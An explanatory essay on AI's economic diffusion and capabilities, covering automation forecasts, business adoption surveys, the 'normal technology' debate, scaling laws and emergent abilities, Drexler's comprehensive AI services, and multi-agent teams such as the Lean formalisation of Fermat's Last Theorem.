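*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. This is probably the most quoted number about automation, and many people took it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would vanish.

Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could technically do. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine features of each job, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and they counted anything above 70% as high risk. They did not try to predict how many jobs would actually be lost,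 which would also depend on wages, costs, regulation and public resistance. Surveys in which AI researchers give dates for single tasks have the same limitation.

Estimates also depend on whether researchers assess whole occupations or individual workers' tasks. In a 2016 OECD paper, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks workers reported doing and found that only 9% of US jobs were highly automatable. Most people in "high-risk" occupations also did tasks that were hard for machines.

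Automation has rarely eliminated whole occupations. Of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation eliminated only one, elevator operator, according to a comparison cited in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026). Other occupations, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because new technology removed the need for them.

Call centres are harder to judge. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% probability of being automated, among the highest on their list. Global call-centre employment nevertheless grew until December 2023, and in October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found it 5.3% below that peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. This may be the start of the automation Frey and Osborne expected, but if so, it comes from general language models that did not exist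 in 2013.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

Some famous forecasts expected change too soon, but others predicted slower change, and one of these can't be judged yet. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by a total of at most 0.66% over ten years. The yearly gain would be hard to notice.

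Acemoglu's calculation multiplies a few shares together. About 20% of the economy's work consists of tasks that AI could affect. Firms would find it profitable to hand 23% of that work to AI within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early AI tools suggested labour savings of about 27% on such tasks, equal to 14.4% of total costs when other expenses are included. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to about 0.53%, because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks and later tasks would be harder.

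The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. It assumes a larger share of exposed work, 40% of GDP, and projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. It projects the strongest boost to annual growth in the early 2030s.

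Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of where it would be profitable for a firm to have a computer-vision system built and maintained for its own tasks. That is a sensible way to cost narrow AI, but a firm that subscribes to a general model avoids much of that expense, so the estimate may be too low for the technology that actually spread.

It is too early to say who is right. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) still describes the effect on labour productivity as uncertain. The boost to growth from some inventions fades once everyone has them. It lasts much longer if the invention leads to many others or makes research more productive, which Acemoglu's calculation leaves out. The writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts of AI's abilities in October 2026 and found that they had recently tended to be too cautious.

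### How many firms and people use AI

The best regular figures for American firms come from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. At first it asked whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and the share that did rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). At the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and a Federal Reserve note (2026) found actual use in line with that by the end of June. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts growth in the year to September 2025 at 68%. This is close to the worked example, a logistic curve with k = 0.5, in which use grows by about 65% a year while users are still rare.

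In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, a much broader question than before. The figure at the end of the year was about 18%. The sudden jump from the old series to the new one is largely due to the change in wording.

Growth has been slower under the new question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, put it at about 18% in April, with 22% expected by autumn. Firms the bureau surveyed over the winter had also expected 22% within six months, according to the working paper of the same title. A rise from 18% to 22% in half a year is what k = 0.5 would give, but little of that rise had happened by April. A few flat months don't prove a slowdown,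 especially as only about 10% of businesses answered the questions in the detailed winter survey.

People use AI more than these figures suggest. Large firms are more likely to adopt it, so the winter figure rises from 18% to 32% when the bureau weights each firm by its number of employees. In a separate survey in November 2025, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, according to Allen. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from employees who use a chatbot even though their employer hasn't adopted AI.

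Most of this use is limited so far. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call it a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think the later steps would hold back its effects even if the methods improved arbitrarily fast.

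Safety is the most important limit in their account. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas, because people can check those more easily. Moving faster can be dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulators enforce such caution, for example by requiring approval for medical devices.

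Organisations are also slow to adopt AI. Much of what employees know about how their workplace runs isn't written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Privacy rules and trade secrets keep other information from AI companies. Developers therefore have to repeat the cycle of trial and correction in each industry, and perhaps in each organisation when the work is complicated.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the evidence for rapid uptake. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer. But this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and opening a free website costs much less than buying a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering,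 fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but had apparently only doubled that number a year later.

These figures describe 2024 and 2025, and some are out of date. The slides, the essay and the guide also mix prediction with advice, because Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators and firms to keep people in charge of consequential decisions. A government that wanted faster adoption could remove some of the limits that their prediction depends on.

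### The reply from chatbots and coding agents

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, is the fullest reply. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The paper's main objection about diffusion is that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, whereas the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. For example, a hospital needs meetings, a contract, technical staff and training sessions before it can install a sepsis predictor, but one of its doctors can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan immediately.

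It backs this up with surveys from 2024 and 2025. In one, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI for something, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. "Using AI" evidently covers so many activities that a headline percentage is a poor measure of how much people rely on it.

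The two sides also disagree about why driverless cars took so long. The AI Futures Project argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, the delay reflects how much data today's systems need, which could improve, rather than a fixed law about dangerous tasks. This is a fair objection to assuming that such tasks will always take two decades. But it doesn't address regulators or the public's demand for cars much safer than human drivers, and those stopped Waymo's freeway rides in 2026.

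Coding agents, programs that write and test software over many steps, are better evidence that narrow systems can spread fast. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in February that such agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically have worked since. By June, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves were describing the adoption of coding agents as exceptionally rapid. Programmers face few regulations, can try a new tool the day it comes out, and can often check the code it writes by running it.

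Even in software, delivery has sped up less than coding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Their explanation is that AI has shortened the time it takes to write code, while people still do most of the work of deciding what to build and delivering something the team can answer for. They also cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

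The 30% figure reflects a real constraint, but it describes the first months of a new tool, before most firms had reorganised around it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that better models won't remove the bottleneck, because people would still make the decisions and be accountable for them, whatever the models could do. That is partly a prediction about what companies will choose. A firm that let agents decide and deliver more might gain an advantage over its rivals, or it might cause a disaster that made other firms more cautious.

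Vinsel (2026), a historian of technology, finds the way people are adopting generative AI so ordinary as to be boring in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may come gradually but denies that this makes it the same kind of technology as earlier inventions. Both could be right, since a technology can spread at the usual speed and still have effects that earlier ones didn't.

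### General models overtook many single-task tools

Firms were expected to fill the economy with separate systems for separate tasks before a general system arrived. Narrow AI, such as spam filters and the programs that choose what appears on social media, did spread widely before 2022, mostly inside other products where people hardly noticed it. But the AI that people knowingly use at work has spread largely through general models.

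The Census Bureau's figures fit this account. Bonney and colleagues found that workers' most common use of generative AI was writing and editing (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). One chatbot now does all of these tasks, though a firm could once have bought a different program for each.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the change, although they draw a different conclusion from it. They describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, where each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. Expert systems required someone to write the rules, while machine learning required only examples. With a language model, a user can often just describe the task, so a translation tool that once took a research team is now a minor project. They warn that the effort has not fallen in this way where errors have serious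 consequences and developers can't easily simulate the work.

Single-task systems are still ahead in driving, with Waymo's software, and in scoring mammograms, with the Swedish program. In both cases a mistake can kill someone, so it helps to have a system with one defined job that engineers can test and regulators can approve. General models have spread fastest where a person can look at the result and discard it.

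General models are also starting to produce narrow tools. Narayanan and Kapoor note that cheap coding has led people to create one-off programs that were not worth writing before. A clinic, for example, might use a general model to write a small program that only handles scheduling. In such cases the general system comes first and produces the narrow one, the reverse of the expected order.

The expected order, with narrow AI before general AI, still holds for invention, since Deep Blue came decades before any useful chatbot, but it holds much less well for use. Many firms haven't yet adopted narrow AI, but this doesn't show that general AI is far away, because general AI can start spreading before narrow AI has finished. Slow adoption outside AI laboratories may also do little to delay the use of AI to improve AI. The AI Futures Project names these laboratories first among the adopters that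 matter most. They are lightly regulated, highly skilled with the tools, and able to use a new model before anyone else can buy it.

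## How general ability came out of training on a single task

The general models that overtook so many single-task tools were trained on only one task, predicting the next piece of a text. They turned out to be able to translate, summarise, answer questions and do sums. This is the best-known case of general ability arising as a by-product of training.

### Why predicting text takes many skills

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. No step in this procedure is specific to translation or arithmetic.

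A model trained only to predict text has to learn other tasks, because the text contains examples of them. To predict the total at the bottom of a shop receipt, it has to add up the prices, and to predict the second column of a phrasebook, it has to translate the first. It can predict much of the text by learning which words usually occur together and memorising passages it sees often. But neither helps it predict the total on a receipt it has never seen, so at some point it can only predict better by getting better at the tasks.

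Radford and colleagues at OpenAI offered this idea as speculation in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), their paper on the model GPT-2. They soon had some accidental evidence for it. They had tried to filter out all training text that wasn't in English, but about 10 megabytes of French slipped through. Brown, Mann and colleagues recall in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-2 could still translate between French and English to some extent.

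### From single games to GPT-3 and after

Developers have to retrain a narrow system for each new task (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). AlphaZero's learning method worked for three board games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. With early language models, developers could start from one model trained on a lot of general text, but they still had to adapt it to each task with thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

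Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid retraining a model for each task. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. They put worked examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. In this method, called few-shot learning, the parameters don't change, so whatever the model picks up from the examples is lost when the prompt is gone.

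On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score beat systems trained specifically for the test. On LAMBADA, where a program has to supply the last word of a passage, worked examples raised GPT-3's score from 76% to 86%, partly because they showed that the answer should be exactly one word. The same examples made the smallest model in the family do much worse. Larger models were therefore better at using a prompt, in addition to storing more knowledge.

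GPT-3 was still weak at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether it learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that some of these abilities can be broken down into memory, knowledge of language, and working out what the user wants from the examples.

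After training a model to predict the next word, developers now train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year reinforcement learning has begun to use as much computing power as next-word prediction, and even more. Reinforcement learning works especially well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of attempts without human help.

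### The scaling law

Developers were willing to pay for models like GPT-3 because they could predict part of the result. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan led the work that made this possible. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that prediction improves with computing power along a simple curve:

L = a × C^(−b)

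Here C is the computing power used in training and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. The constant a depends on the text and on how it is divided into tokens. The exponent b determines how fast the loss falls, and Kaplan and colleagues put it at about 0.05.

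With b = 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2.30, which means it gives the correct token a typical probability of 10%. Ten times the computing power lowers the loss to 2.05 and raises the probability to about 13%. A hundred times the computing power lowers the loss by 21%. Halving the loss requires 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power.

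These returns are poor but very regular. The trend held while computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million, and GPT-3 extended it by another factor of 100 with only slight deviation. A laboratory could therefore fit the curve to small models and estimate the loss of a large one before training it. The network's design seemed to matter much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold with little effect on the loss.

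The law summarises measurements, and nobody has proved that it must continue to hold. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero, which makes sense because no one can predict another person's next word perfectly. The law holds only if developers increase the size of the model and the amount of text together. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computing power on larger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla later beat larger models that had been trained on too little text for their size. One of these was Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used similar computing power.

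Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text may run out later this decade. Models can, however, generate some of their own training material. Better methods can also shift the whole curve, and METR has calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Nobody can tell from a lower loss which tasks a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For three-digit addition, a standard example, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion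 and 80% for one with 175 billion. If useful skills can appear this abruptly, dangerous ones might too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of n tokens right with probability p^n. For a ten-token answer this gives:

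| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, a steady improvement from 80% to 95% accuracy per token looks like a leap from 11% to 60% of answers correct. At 50% per token, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

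Schaeffer and colleagues then tested this explanation. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. When they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough pass mark. They did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

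Wei and colleagues had already seen part of the problem on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss improved while the scores stayed close to chance. They argued that exact matching couldn't be the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. This argument is weaker than it seems, because multiple-choice answers are also scored as all-or-nothing.

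Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can mislead too. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, it gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also cite a 2024 study in which Du and colleagues tracked models of three sizes during training. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, the models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain threshold, whatever their size, and then improved quickly. The jumps remained on two exam benchmarks when Du and colleagues used smoother scores.

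Some tasks do require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without enough layers, regardless of the scoring method. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training, which suggests that the models reorganised internally.

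The most helpful later result comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned the method and one that hadn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained a single model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. The two groups remained under a continuous score, so the scoring had not created them.

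Averaging may also explain a result that seems to contradict Du's. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang analysed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. Averages over so many models would hide jumps in any one of them.

The scoring explanation removes much of the mystery, but new skills can still come as a surprise. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is of little use to someone who needs the correct answer, so it often makes sense to give credit only for fully correct answers. Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well, but they can't be nearly as sure when it will acquire a particular skill.

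### The universal-prediction argument

Genewein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that better prediction could lead to general intelligence. Their argument starts with an ideal method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s. The method combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, and a program's weight halves with every extra bit of its length. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the short program that lists even numbers therefore counts for much more than a longer one that lists even numbers up to 8 and then switches to something else. No other method makes smaller total errors, averaged over everything a computer could generate, with simpler sources counting for more.

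AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure, combines this predictor with planning. Recent theoretical work suggests that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does.

Language models are connected to Solomonoff's method because prediction and compression are the same problem. A computer can store a token that a model predicted with probability p in about −log₂(p) bits, so better predictions let it store a text in less space. Solomonoff's method amounts to searching for the shortest programs that reproduce the data. A large network that learns to predict a huge variety of text can therefore count as a rough approximation to it that is computable in practice. Adding planning would then approximate AIXI. If this is right, no known theoretical barrier prevents the current approach from reaching superintelligence.

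Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains. The theory describes a limit but doesn't establish how close a network of practical size will come to it. The ideal predictor also learns from everything it observes, whereas a language model's parameters are fixed after training.

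Learning to act is a further problem because records of people's decisions leave out some of the information a model needs. For example, a medical record may list a treatment but not everything the doctor noticed about the patient. A model trained to imitate such records may copy decisions without learning when they are right.

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, proposes another limit, called the abstraction barrier. Suppose developers trained a modern model on the same amount of text, but the text contained only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. The proofs that AI found in 2026 show that models can use existing concepts to go well beyond what people had managed with them, but the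 proofs are weaker evidence about whether a model could invent the basic concepts of a new science from raw observations.

### The case for new designs

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. In his 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" he proposed a system built around a world model, an internal simulator that predicts the result of each possible action. The system would plan by trying out actions in the simulator. It would learn largely by watching the world and predict the important features of a scene instead of every pixel.

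One of LeCun's arguments against language models uses the same arithmetic as the scoring dispute. If each token has a small chance of introducing an error, a long answer will almost certainly fail. At 99% accuracy per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. This assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but current models often check their work and start again, and coding agents can run a program to see whether it works. By 2026 AI had produced long computer-checked proofs. In one case that Genewein and colleagues list, it had translated about 500,000 lines of software into another programming language in under two weeks.

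LeCun's other objections have held up better. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that text prediction, later fine-tuning and extra computing time when the model is used will not be enough for human-level AI. They expect developers to add most of the missing abilities to the present design, though they can't rule out that some will require a new one. Aguirre argued similarly in 2025 that continual learning and planning already existed to some degree and that known techniques would probably improve them.

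Continual learning means improving through experience after training has finished. Developers can't simply keep training a model on whatever it encounters, because new material can overwrite what it learned earlier. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Developers work around the problem by letting models keep notes and search them later. Software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly perfect without changing the model's parameters. But keeping notes isn't the same as gaining skill through practice, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the clear limitations of today's models.

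Planning has improved the most. Genewein and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which models struggled to make good decisions in interactive environments. In 2026, Astra coped well with the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, and agents completed software projects that took days. These successes come mostly from games and code, where a model can try something and immediately see whether it worked, but plans for a company or a hospital rarely give such quick feedback.

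There is good evidence that language models can form simple world models. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model's internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces, and when the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, its next moves changed to match. The physical world is much harder to model, and LeCun's case for a different design is strongest there. But AI's weaknesses in visual tracking and household robotics don't prove that the present design can't improve.

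Researchers have been too quick before to blame a model's design for its failures. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or its training task might be the reason. Google's PaLM later did better than chance on the same test. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM had the same basic architecture as GPT-3, with about three times as many parameters.

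### How far general ability arose by itself

People made many of the choices that produced GPT-3. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes, partly by selecting pages that resembled writing they considered good, and added books and Wikipedia. They gave more weight to the sources they trusted most, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered web text.

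GPT-3's developers also chose the model's size to test whether greater scale would produce a system that could switch between tasks as easily as people do. They were therefore aiming for general ability, even though nobody programmed the separate skills. Aguirre suggests that developers "grow" or "find" a model's parameters more than they craft them, but people still define the score that guides the search for those parameters.

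It is fair to say that GPT-2 learned its French "by itself", since its developers had tried to keep French out of its training data. The phrase describes today's models less well, especially in mathematics and programming, where they are most impressive, because developers now train them directly for those skills. Some abilities still come as a surprise. Wei and colleagues thought that nobody knew the full range of tasks a language model could do from a prompt, and developers still have to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

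## Whether a general system could form out of many narrow ones

Developers reached broad ability by training one large model on text. A collection of narrow systems, each able to do only one kind of task, might also reach it by passing work to one another. No one person could design a jet engine, fly the plane and treat a sick passenger, but the people who work in aviation do all three between them. Some researchers expect general AI to arise in a similar way.

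### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) set out the fullest version of this idea, which he called comprehensive AI services. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translating a document is a service, and so is detecting pedestrians for the software that steers a car. Each task has a clear end. A translation system might need to know a lot of history and chemistry to translate well, but it would use that knowledge only for translating.

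People keep wanting new things, so no fixed list of services could cover every task. Drexler therefore includes services that develop other services. One might work out what a client wants, while others design a system, test it and fix the faults that users report. He regards this open-ended capacity to develop new abilities as general intelligence, which the collection can have as a whole even if no single system in it does.

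He pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers the tasks it can do. To route a request, software turns the task into a list of numbers and looks for the service with the most similar list. The online retailer Alibaba already recommended products this way, with billions of items and customers. If a request falls into a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive service trains a new system to fill it. Still broader services would back it up by researching how to build such systems.

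Drexler expected the services to remain separate because specialists are more efficient. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and he thought an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. GPT-3 came out a year later, and one model can now translate, plan a journey and write software. He seems to have underestimated how much the same knowledge helps with different tasks. His argument about cost has held up better, since a firm with millions of simple requests has good reason to handle them with a small, cheap model.

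### AI research as one of the services

Drexler argues that if advances in AI can gradually automate every human task, they can also gradually automate AI research, since the parts of that research people still do are human tasks.

AI development consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing networks, improving training methods, writing benchmarks and laying out chips. None of them requires a general system, so developers can automate them one at a time. By 2017 they had programs that searched for better network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search. Better components lead to better research tools, which help produce the next components, so the technology improves recursively without any machine having to rewrite itself. Whether this loop would speed up or die out depends on how fast further progress gets harder.

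The argument depends on its first premise, that AI can automate every human task, which many sceptics would reject. The argument also leaves open what kind of AI will do the work. So far, AI companies have automated much of their research with general models that write code and run experiments, and much less of it with separate specialist services.

### The global brain, group agents and markets

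The idea of a mind made of many connected parts is much older than Drexler's report. In the 1930s H. G. Wells proposed a "World Brain", a constantly updated encyclopaedia that would bring together everything people knew. Peter Russell's book *The Global Brain* (1982) compared people linked by telecommunications to the cells of a brain. In the 1990s Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen, researchers in Brussels, suggested that the web could learn by strengthening the links readers often followed and weakening those they neglected, much as connections between neurons change with use.

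In these proposals, people do most of the thinking and the network connects them. Drexler's services could do nearly all the work, with people as their clients. Drexler also rejects the assumption, common among writers on the global brain, that a network with enough connections is a single mind.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a version in which the members are AI systems that are already general. They borrow the idea of a group agent from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that an organisation can have beliefs and goals distinct from its members'. Suppose a three-person committee will hire a candidate only if she is both skilled and honest. Ann thinks she is both, Ben thinks she is skilled but dishonest, and Carla thinks she is honest but unskilled. If the committee votes on each quality separately, both pass by two votes to one and it hires her, although Ben and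 Carla think it shouldn't. A fully automated company could reach decisions of its own in the same way.

AI systems could also trade with one another, so that prices would direct work to whichever system does it best, without a central planner. But central planning might work better for AI than it does for people. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others, while an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

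### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together can do what a general AI could, although no single agent in it is general.

In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. A coordinating agent assigns a second to find market news and company filings. A third, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth, which can run code, analyses the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary.

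Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because the best general model costs too much for most tasks. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent also help by letting agents find and use one another's tools and skills. The network will remain sparse if connecting an agent stays expensive, but it could grow very quickly if connecting becomes nearly free.

A patchwork AGI might have no clear date of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. A network that included people would still count, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow or physical jobs.

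The financial example is less convincing in 2026 than it was in 2025, because one agent can now search, read filings, run code and write the report. The four agents mainly lacked access to each other's tools, and a developer can give all the tools to one agent. Pooling is also limited, because a network can fill a gap in one member's skills only if another member has the missing skill or can build a system that does. Today's models don't learn lastingly from practice, for example, and connecting a thousand of them doesn't by itself change that.

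### How a team divides its work, and where it goes wrong

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 shows the mechanism in detail. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days turning a simplified version of his proof into code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Anthropic says its first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

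They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind it, describes the platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The tree split the problem into pieces, which came to 29,511 theorems by the end. Most of the routing also happened through the tree, since agents used it to decide what to prove next. Each statement had a description in ordinary language, so agents could find and reuse what others had done. The tree thus served as a shared memory for agents that could each keep track of only part of the project.

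Lean checked every proof, but it can't determine whether an unproved statement is true or worth trying to prove. Other agents usually examined a statement before anyone worked on it, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* notes that this caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent examined a lemma that a colleague had expected to take days and found that the proof needed a theorem that the project had estimated would take months.

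Checking matters because small errors add up over a long project. If a project has 100 parts and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole comes out right 37% of the time. If a checker catches half of the errors and the agents fix them, this rises to 61%, and if it catches nine in ten, it rises to about 90%. An agent that checks a copy of itself may well share its blind spots, but the proof checker Lean doesn't have this weakness. This is probably one reason so many of the successes of agent teams have been in mathematics and programming.

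Communication also gets harder as a team grows. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk, and a team of 950 has more than 450,000. A lead agent or a shared record reduces the number of conversations, but a mistake in the lead agent's plan or the record can mislead everyone.

Some work can't be split at all. By a formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl suggested in 1967, n workers speed up a job by a factor of

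1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

where f is the share of the job that they can do in parallel. If f is 90%, ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast. No number of agents can reach ten times, because the remaining tenth has to happen in sequence.

### What large teams have achieved

Few of the famous projects compared their team of agents with a single agent, but Anthropic did so for its 2025 research tool. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the work and creates others to search in parallel. According to Glasp's *Agents as Teammates*, the team beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests. By Anthropic's count, the team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so the gain may owe as much to extra computing as to teamwork.

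Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by giving single agents and teams the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

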